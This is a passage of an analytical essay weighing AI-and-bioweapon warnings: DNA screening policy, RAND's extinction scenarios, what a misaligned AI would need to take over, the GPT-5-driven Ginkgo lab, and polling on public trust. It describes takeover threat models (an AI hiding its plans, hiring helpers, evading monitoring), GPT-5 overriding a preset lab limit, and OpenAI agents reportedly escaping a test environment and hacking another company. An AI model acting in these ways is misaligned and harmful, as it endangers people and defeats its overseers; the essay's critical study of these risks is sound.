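In June 2026, many people on opposite sides of this argument signed a letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to check their orders and customers. NSCEB (2026), the US biotechnology commission, counted 69 signatories. The full list, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), includes the heads of the largest AI companies, *AI Snake Oil* co-author Sayash Kapoor, and Nathan Lambert and Aviya Skowron, who both work on open models. It also includes Jason Kwon, who put OpenAI's case against SB 1047 in 2024, and Zach Graves, the foundation's head, who told Bordelon in 2023 that worrying about very unlikely existential risks could lead people down "very strange philosophical rabbit holes".

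The signatories could agree partly because they claimed so little. They called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that nobody needed a particular view of AI to support screening. This was far more careful than most of the warnings of 2023. But the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the executives as warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". People who saw only the headline might accuse the executives of an exaggeration they had taken some trouble to avoid.

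Screening is also much older than chatbots, so the problem it addresses could not have been invented to sell Claude or ChatGPT. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the concern to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from synthetic DNA. DNA companies had screening software by the middle of that decade and formed a consortium with voluntary rules in 2009.

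It is also hard to see how screening would protect an AI company from its rivals. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out, the burden falls on companies that make DNA and hardly at all on companies that make AI models. A cynic could reply that AI executives like screening because it makes them look responsible while another industry pays. This objection has some merit, and signing the letter is weak evidence that an executive would accept costly rules on AI. But screening could still work even if another industry pays for it.

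DNA companies have more to gain from mandatory screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that already screens its orders, complains that screening is expensive and that competitors who skip it may win the business. A mandatory rule would remove their advantage, which would benefit his company as well as public safety. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the challenges for this policy, even though she recommends making it enforceable. So the charge still applies in part to controls on materials, though the part about AI companies does not. These controls also depend much less on disputed evidence about what chatbots can do.

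### Support from an administration that opposes AI rules

The Trump administration has been hostile to most AI regulation, and Sacks was one of its most outspoken members on the subject, but the administration has still supported rules on dangerous biology. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan calls for DNA screening. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research that also requires monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

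The US government issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from government-certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

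These officials had no wish to help Anthropic or to justify controls on AI models, so their support is good evidence that one can worry about synthetic DNA without wanting AI laws. It is weaker evidence that AI has made the problem worse, because they could have adopted the same policy for the older reasons. They also acted slowly. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the Biden administration's screening framework (described on the ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page), and the new policy came 15 months after his deadline.

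王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports reactions that the journal *Science* collected. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he wasn't sure that the responsible agency would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT was pleased that the government had at least begun but noted that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close this gap.

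Amodei's proposals of September 2026 would affect AI companies much more directly. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast they develop AI, and cooperation between governments. None of these measures is specific to biology. Coordination among the leading companies is also much easier to attack as self-serving than DNA screening is, because competitors who agree to slow down may be protecting their lead. That objection would need an answer even if Amodei is sincere.

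Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, doesn't regulate anyone. According to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, it will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing computing power, credits for their own models, access and technical support. This costs them less than giving the promised £200 million in cash, and it gets British scientists used to their products. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser.

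Companies are helping to pay for a public response to a risk they warn about. Critics of Open Philanthropy's network in Washington would recognise this arrangement. The government says the lab will be an independent non-profit. Outsiders will be better able to judge its independence once it has to publish something that OpenAI or Anthropic dislikes.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who also spoke to *Science*, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a natural pandemic even if the warnings about AI were wrong.

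## Does the bioweapon example support claims about misaligned AI?

DNA screening and vaccines would be worth having even if no AI system ever turned against people, but some people who warn about bioweapons mainly worry that one will. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people developing AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone this decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the probability at more than 10% within ten years. Bioweapons are one of the ways they fear this could happen, according to *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech* (Hamzelou, 2026).

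Spread evenly over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median of 0.2% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Both figures could be right, since the danger may grow and an AI could kill people in other ways. But an estimate like Hubinger's has to rest mostly on beliefs about future AI, because biosecurity experts' forecasts are far too low to support it.

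### What changes without a human attacker

The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, classifies takeover by a misaligned AI as an accident rather than as misuse. A person who misuses a chatbot supplies the motive, money and physical labor. Without such a person, an argument about misaligned AI needs at least four more premises.

- The AI has a goal that leads it to kill or disable people. It needn't have anything like human hatred. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an agent with a broad research objective, outside tools and weak oversight might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. But that is still far from a sustained plan to attack humanity.
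- It obtains materials and labour, which means working through people, robots or both.
- Nobody notices and stops it in time, including its developer, its suppliers and anyone it hires.
- The pathogen does far more harm than any known pandemic. COVID-19, for comparison, killed about 0.4% of the world's population.

If the four premises are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is about 6%. But the last three probably aren't independent, because an AI able to hide a large project would also be better at hiring people and designing pathogens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is very capable, and that each of those three premises has a 90% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to about 18%. So a sceptic can't dismiss the scenario just by counting its steps,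 though an advocate still has to argue for each one.

### What novice studies can tell us

A chatbot's failure to help amateurs is weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could do if it planned an attack itself. The novices in the Active Site trial had to ask the right questions and do the work themselves. An AI with its own plan wouldn't depend on a beginner's questions, and it could try to hire professionals.

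The trial does bear on the premise about labour. If an AI had to rely on untrained helpers who followed its written instructions, most of them would probably fail, as most participants did. This makes it less plausible that an AI of 2025 could have used amateurs to do the physical work, but it is little evidence about a later AI that employs trained virologists.

A positive result would have limits too. If a future trial found that LLMs made novices five times as likely to succeed, the risk of terrorism would look greater, and amateurs would look more useful as helpers to a misaligned AI. But in such a trial the researchers choose the goal, supply the materials and use a harmless virus, so the result couldn't show that an AI would start such a project, get away with it or kill everyone.

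### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND examined the extinction claim in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* as an analysis of scenarios. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they tried to work out in detail how an AI could use each of three familiar threats to kill every human being, but didn't ask whether it would try.

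The study's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. This was a good choice because a single convincing scenario would refute it.

| Threat | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war, using all 12,000 or more warheads | Most likely not | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Designed pathogens | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
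| Faster climate change from carbon dioxide | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. His team thought a combination of designed pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. But if 1% of the population avoided infection, about 80 million people would survive, however lethal the pathogens were.

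The team concluded that an AI would need four things for any of these scenarios: a goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He calls the possibility of extinction "not absurd" but considers it too uncertain to justify giving up the benefits of AI.

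In the pandemic scenario, it is particularly hard to explain how the AI would keep running without humans. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, so an AI that killed those people would soon stop working too. It would first need robots that could take over their work. Robots that capable could probably also run a laboratory, which would make the scenario much more plausible, but only in a world quite different from the present one.

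Extinction may also be too strict a test. If a misaligned AI only had to stop people from switching it off, disabling governments for a while might be enough, and survivors in remote places wouldn't matter much. The AI would still have to keep its machines running during the chaos. So a speaker needs to say whether the claim is about mass death, loss of control or extinction, because each requires different evidence.

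### How likely is extinction by disease?

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that engineered pandemics had about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. An existential catastrophe means extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, criticises Ord's case in a series of posts. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with Ord's argument that biotechnology is becoming available to far more people. Ord said the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" could become thousands or millions of times larger.

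Ord's argument is about the number of attempts. If a thousand times as many people could try to kill everyone, someone is more likely to try, but each attempt may be no more likely to succeed. The argument is also about rare, murderous human beings, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI would behave like them. Ord gave a separate and higher estimate for misaligned AI, about 1 in 10.

Thorstad has also written that experts widely believe existential biorisk this century is quite low. A reader objected that he cited only a few sources for this, including some health researchers at King's College London and a panel that one of them had convened. The reader thought Thorstad might be right about expert opinion but was much too confident, which is what he accuses others of. The objection seems fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys don't settle the matter either, because their main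 questions were about outbreaks that kill 100,000 people, and a person could think such an outbreak fairly likely and extinction almost impossible.

Past pandemics are an imperfect guide to how harmful a designed pathogen could be. In 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026), Richard Moulange rejects the saying that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist. He argues that people already make materials stronger than any in nature and could make worse pathogens too. Even so, a pathogen could be much worse than any in history and still leave billions of people alive.

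The best-known experiment on AI-designed viruses used viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute made and tested 285 designs, of which 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus they were based on, which supports Moulange's point, but all 16 were close relatives of natural viruses.

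*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by someone who uses AI in bioengineering, argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent a virus from nothing. It rejects the "AI doomer" idea of a civilisation-ending supervirus, and also criticises biologists who dismiss the danger. This is awkward for anyone who wants to cite biosecurity experts in support of extinction claims, since even an expert who is worried about AI-designed viruses may not agree.

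Thorstad raises a different objection in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), arguing that people overestimate the value of reducing such risks, partly because they ignore the dangers that survivors would face later. If every later century carries a 20% chance of extinction, people who survive this one can expect four more centuries on average, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.04 centuries, or four years. If the later risk is only 0.1% a century, they can expect 999 more, and the same cut gains about ten centuries. So a speaker who insists that the world will stay extremely dangerous weakens the case for a one-off safety measure.

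In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the argument that Thorstad attacks, which starts from the number of people the future could hold, perhaps 10^52. It's hard to be confident that later risks will stay high. If there is a 10% chance that they fall to 0.1% a century and a 90% chance that they stay at 20%, the expected number of later centuries is about 100, compared with four if they were certain to stay at 20%. I think this is a good reply about how much prevention is worth, but it doesn't make it any more likely that an AI could kill everyone with a pathogen.

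### Who would do the laboratory work?

After the Stanford study appeared in a journal, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) noted that this kind of biology still involves a huge amount of manual work. An AI might pay someone else to do it. According to the Argentine news site El Destape, Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress considers this a more immediate threat than a machine acting alone. The helper might not know what the work was for, since some companies already run experiments for clients they never meet. But each extra person could become suspicious or make a mistake, and the AI would find it as hard to pass on tacit knowledge as a human organiser would.

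A misaligned AI could also use an automated laboratory. In September 2026, El Destape reported that Jason Kelly, head of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, had tested this with a laboratory directed by OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI supposedly could not take control because staff refused to give it the substances it requested. The report would be very relevant evidence if it accurately described an experiment.

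The published experiment, described by Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, used GPT-5 to find a cheaper way of making proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria. The product was a harmless fluorescent protein that biologists often use for tests. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six months, the team tested about 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work.

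People did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols and prepared and loaded the ingredients, while software rejected designs that broke preset limits. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty says humans also chose the scientific goal. The biggest improvement came after GPT-5 got internet access and a rival team's paper, but Ginkgo improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the gain was due to GPT-5.

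Smith and colleagues don't report testing whether GPT-5 would try to take over the laboratory or whether staff would refuse a dangerous request. The closest result is a design in which GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients. This made the total too large, and the researchers changed the software to prevent it. GPT-5 also suggested new ingredients, and staff bought the ones that were for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes.

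Perhaps Kelly told an interviewer that people in such a laboratory could refuse, and someone presented his remark as a finding. Ginkgo and OpenAI's second project, which The Information describes as a contest between a top scientist and AI models to design proteins, wasn't a takeover test either.

Others have cited the February experiment as a reason to worry more. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* uses it to introduce a warning by Stephen Turner that AI is making biological engineering more accessible, then mentions fears of extinction through engineered pandemics. Making a fluorescent protein cheaper is very weak evidence for a risk of extinction or for the claim that staff would stop a hostile AI.

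Ginkgo's commercial interests don't consistently favour one interpretation. *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (Buntz, 2026) notes that the company sells the robotic equipment used in the experiment and that its share price jumped after the announcement. Ginkgo's press release (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026) advertised "minimal human involvement", but by September people were citing the same laboratory as proof that humans were firmly in charge.

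A more recent system has similar limits. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (November 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People built it, prepared and restocked its supplies, and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Turner still thinks such laboratories lower the barriers to risky work, because the person who requests an experiment no longer has to supply the expertise.

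The physical bottleneck is therefore real, but engineers are trying to remove it for good commercial and scientific reasons. Some safeguards would help against both human and AI attackers. For example, a DNA supplier can reject a dangerous order whoever placed it. Filters and account bans are less useful against a misaligned AI because they mainly stop users, and the AI might act without a user.

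### What the pathogen gained over nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives a well-known version of the nanotechnology story. An AI orders custom-made molecules by email and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them, and they form the first tiny factory. This story already involves a supplier and a human helper, so replacing the factory with a pathogen removes the most speculative technology, but the AI would still have to obtain materials and labour and keep its plan secret.

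The change did make the story easier to take seriously. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology as part of the most extreme claims about AI, and his team studied pathogens and other known threats instead. They could at least start from the size of past plagues and the number of people who would have to die, while nobody has comparable figures for nanomachines that don't exist.

But when a claim rests on known science, other people can check it. An early abstract of *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* states that models such as GPT-4 could already provide information that could have enabled historical bioweapons efforts to succeed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with veterans of those efforts give reason to doubt this. Claims about nanotechnology were harder to check. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed whether molecular factories were possible, but there were no veterans of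 a nanotechnology weapons programme to interview, and no one could run a trial with 153 novices.

A listener who accepts the pathogen story may also think only of terrorists and vaccines, which is a considerable drawback for a speaker who is mainly worried about misaligned AI. The nanotechnology story requires listeners who accept it to think about superintelligent AI, because nobody else in the story could build the machines.

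### Is it only an illustration?

Advocates can reply that the pathogen is just one example, and that showing one attack would fail doesn't rule out others. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you at chess without knowing which moves they will play. Similarly, a superintelligent AI might find a method that no human has thought of.

Ruling out one example doesn't refute the general claim, but it can greatly lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an AI had ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 40%, and ruling out the pathogen lowers it only to 37%. If instead the pathogen has a 35% chance and the only other way has a 5% chance, ruling out the pathogen lowers the total from about 38% to 5%. A speaker who calls the pathogen an illustration is claiming that the real situation resembles the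 first case, and should say what the other ways are.

The pathogen plan and its alternatives also aren't really independent. If the plan fails because the AI can't get reliable helpers or hide its purchases, the same difficulty probably affects most of the alternatives. Evidence that an AI would struggle with either task should therefore lower a person's confidence in the whole argument much more than evidence about a narrower problem, such as a particular laboratory skill.

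In the chess comparison, we expect the grandmaster to win because grandmasters have beaten amateurs many thousands of times. No superintelligent AI has a record of defeating humanity, so the case for expecting one to win has to rest on arguments about how capable AI will become and what goals it will have. A vivid example of a pathogen can't replace those arguments.

Critics complain that an illustration can never be wrong, so no evidence can count against the claim it illustrates. This complaint is justified when a speaker cites virology scores as evidence for AI takeover, then dismisses a disappointing laboratory trial because the pathogen was only an example. It's much less justified when the speaker treats both results as weak evidence and explains what would change their mind. RAND's team named a hypothesis that a single scenario could refute. An advocate could do something similar for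 the physical premises, for example by agreeing to lower their estimate if automated laboratories still need skilled staff at every stage in 2030.

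## What do surveys and experiments show about how audiences react?

The arguments so far are about whether the bioweapon example should make audiences trust a speaker less, not whether it has. Audiences may keep trusting a speaker who uses a weak example if few of them hear the rebuttal, and they may lose a lot of trust over a sound example if they think it sounds like science fiction. Pollsters have mostly measured how much people worry about AI, but someone can worry about a danger while distrusting the person who warned of it.

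### Which dangers worry the public?

When people give their own reasons for worrying about AI, bioweapons are not among the leading ones. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Asked why, 27% of this group mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, 18% mentioned inaccurate information and 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. and his team searched the internet for common worries and listed 16 of them before surveying 403 people in October 2025. The list included armed drones and the suffering of AI systems, but not bioweapons.

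Pollsters have rarely asked about bioweapons directly. The four surveys that come closest are the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress; a YouGov survey (2026); the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026); and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Answers |
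| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance" to develop biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or to blackmail users | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
| YouGov, March to April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | Concern about "the creation of harmful weapons" | 44% very concerned, 28% somewhat |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, or no regulation | 78% for standards, 8% for no regulation |
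| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Whether people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents worried them more | 52% people, 33% agents |

None of these questions is about bioweapons alone. Someone who feared only blackmail would have answered yes to Demand Progress's question. The AI Policy Institute's respondents may have wanted guardrails mainly against loss of control, or may just have disliked having no regulation. Support for the same standards fell to 66% when the alternative was a ban on more powerful AI.

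YouGov's survey is the best of the four for comparing dangers, though it didn't specify the kind of weapons. Weapons ranked twelfth of 15 dangers by the share of people who were very concerned. Deepfakes ranked first at 63%, and job losses got 45%. Each person rated a random ten of the 15, so only about 730 people rated each danger, and the one-point gap between jobs and weapons is too small to be meaningful. Most people were at least somewhat concerned about weapons, as they were about nearly every other danger on the list.

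The Quinnipiac result suggests that audiences are initially more receptive to warnings about misuse than to warnings about misaligned AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults two weeks earlier, reports the same order. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

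People still seem to care about loss of control. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers.

There is also some evidence that people find a pathogen an easier threat to believe in. In 2023, YouGov found that 53% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a pandemic could end the human race, a larger share than for AI. But 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons. When YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 26% chose a pandemic. Nuclear war might therefore be a more believable example of how humanity could end, at least for this audience.

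Public concern about AI has risen, which weakly suggests that disappointing evidence about bioweapons has not led people to dismiss AI warnings in general. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% of YouGov respondents in late 2024 were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By April 2026 the figure was 45%. But concern might have risen even further without the bioweapon example, and a lot else happened in those months.

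Concern about AI also ranks fairly low among voters' priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### What happens when researchers test messages?

Unlike a poll of existing opinion, a message test measures how people respond to particular arguments. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person did this 15 times. These choices let the researchers rank the messages without rating scales, which some people use more generously than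 others.

Messages about jobs and children did best in this test, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in between and did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Respondents may have thought more of nuclear weapons than of germs, though, and there was no cyberattack theme for comparison. The scores are also only relative, so a message can rank low without putting anyone off.

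In a much larger experiment, over 10,000 participants read different accounts of AI. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people were more concerned about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Neither experiment seems to have measured whether people trusted the speaker.

The closest evidence comes from focus groups. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The argument in July was that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

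In August the firm replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The new version persuaded people much more, and they no longer saw the catastrophic risks as fearmongering. Most hadn't heard of the incident. The story may not have been the only cause, since the firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction.

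The focus groups suggest that a checkable event persuades sceptical listeners better than a famous person's opinion. This counts against the bioweapon example, which is supported only by allegations such as those in the Gujarat case. But the script warned of catastrophe in general, so the conservatives' reaction can't be attributed to bioweapons. Participants also supported the script's six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not need to convince people of that risk to get the policies adopted.

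### Worried, but not trusting

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore be in both groups. Many Americans worry about the risk even though they distrust AI company leaders, the best-known people warning about it.

It also isn't clear that people distrust these leaders for exaggerating. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Critics such as David Sacks accuse Anthropic of spreading fear, whereas most of the public seems to think that AI companies are too careless. When pollsters ask only whether people trust these leaders, the answers don't distinguish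 between these complaints. Many people who use the bioweapon example are academics or campaigners, whom these questions don't cover.

A simpler reason why the public has not penalised anyone for using the bioweapon example may be that few people noticed it. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that warnings about AI and biology have barely reached the public. It discusses a survey in which people expected AI to improve biosecurity, but acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking of help with the next COVID-19 rather than of engineered pathogens.

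### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Researchers who study weather warnings have measured something closer to a loss of credibility. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

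Other studies found weaker effects. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Frequent false alarms made them less likely to follow advice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms didn't help much, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more. This may be the most useful finding for people who warn about AI and bioweapons, since they rarely give a probability.

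A warning about pandemics is less clearly a false alarm if a year passes without one. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, and a forecaster who keeps announcing a 70% chance of rain will be shown wrong within months if it rains on only three days in ten. But suppose someone puts the risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% a year. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if that estimate is right, and 99.7% if the true risk is ten times lower. A quiet decade is therefore almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. Even with a risk of 3% a year, the chance of ten quiet years would be about 74%.

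Listeners may instead remember only that someone warned of a catastrophe that didn't happen, even if safeguards helped prevent it.

Some claims that accompany the warning can be proved wrong much sooner, such as Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast or the claim that chatbots help novices in a laboratory. The weather research is a better guide to what happens when claims like these are proved wrong. But it mostly concerns repeated warnings that ask people to do something disruptive, such as leave home, and most people who hear about AI and bioweapons don't have to do anything.

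### Legislators, biologists and developers

The evidence about legislators is anecdotal. Mitt Romney said testimony had frightened him, and Ted Lieu thought the people warning of existential threats were sincere. Governments have also adopted measures on biological risk since 2023, which would be surprising if officials had stopped believing in the danger altogether. But officials may have had older reasons for acting, and they may still distrust AI companies.

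The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Only 17% of those who reported their government experience, at most 19 people, had worked in or for Congress, so the survey can't show what legislators think.

The same survey is more useful on specialists. Of those who answered its questions on biological and chemical weapons, 33% said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development, 37% expected it to within two or three years, and only 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. But just 25 people answered these questions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, so 12% is three people. The respondents were experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, not necessarily biologists.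 The think tank worked with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk.

These specialists evidently hadn't dismissed the danger, but they may still have distrusted the people who publicise it. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues resurveyed after the disappointing Active Site result didn't lower their risk estimates either. Nobody seems to have asked whether those forecasters thought less of anyone who had predicted a bigger effect. The evidence of distrust among biologists comes from individuals who have publicly criticised the warnings, and they may not be typical.

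The closest evidence on how developers of open-weight models might react comes from surveys of AI experts in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns from 24. Weapons and cyberattacks, which formed a single category, ranked first, chosen by 26.8%. Random choice would have given each category 12.5%, so the category had a clear lead but was far from a consensus choice. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Neither result is specific to people who release open models, who have more reason than most to resent the bioweapon example because it is used to argue against such releases.

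The evidence on how defenders of open models react is anecdotal and mixed. 1a3orn's audit and the angry comment about "self-serving nonsense" show that some of them lost trust, or never had any. But others who work on open models signed the letter on DNA screening alongside the heads of AI companies.

### An experiment that would test it

No published study seems to have directly tested whether bioweapon examples make audiences trust a speaker less, though this wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning about AI that uses either a bioweapon or another example, such as a cyberattack, with the same speaker and conclusion. Half of each group would then read a correction, for instance that a controlled trial found no significant benefit to novices from using AI. Everyone would rate their trust in the speaker before the warning, after it and at the end.

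*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) already has most of the structure the new experiment needs. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles and answered the questions again. One group's packet was about severe, large-scale risks. The new experiment would add the correction and the questions about trust.

Both the drop in trust after a correction and the net change from the starting level would matter, because the drop alone could make the bioweapon example seem much more damaging than it is overall. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, the bioweapon warning raises trust by six points and its correction lowers it by eight, while the cyberattack warning raises trust by two points and its correction lowers it by three. The correction lowers trust in the speaker who used the bioweapon example by five points more, but that speaker's net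 loss is only one point larger, at two points instead of one.

If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference. They would need fewer if they also asked about trust beforehand. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.7, about 400 people per group would be enough, or 1,600 in total, which is an ordinary size for an opinion poll.

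The corrections would have to be equally strong, or the experiment would only show that a strong correction damages credibility more than a weak one. The researchers should also ask whether participants believe the speaker's next warning, about misaligned AI, since many people who use the bioweapon example care most about misalignment. They should also test a cautious warning, such as "we cannot rule this out", to see whether it loses less credibility after the correction than a confident one.

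Interpreting the results would still require an estimate of how many people hear a correction in real life. If one listener in ten does, a five-point loss averages half a point across the whole audience. Virologists and congressional staff are much more likely to hear a correction, so the experiment would be most valuable with them, though it would be hard to recruit 1,600 of either.
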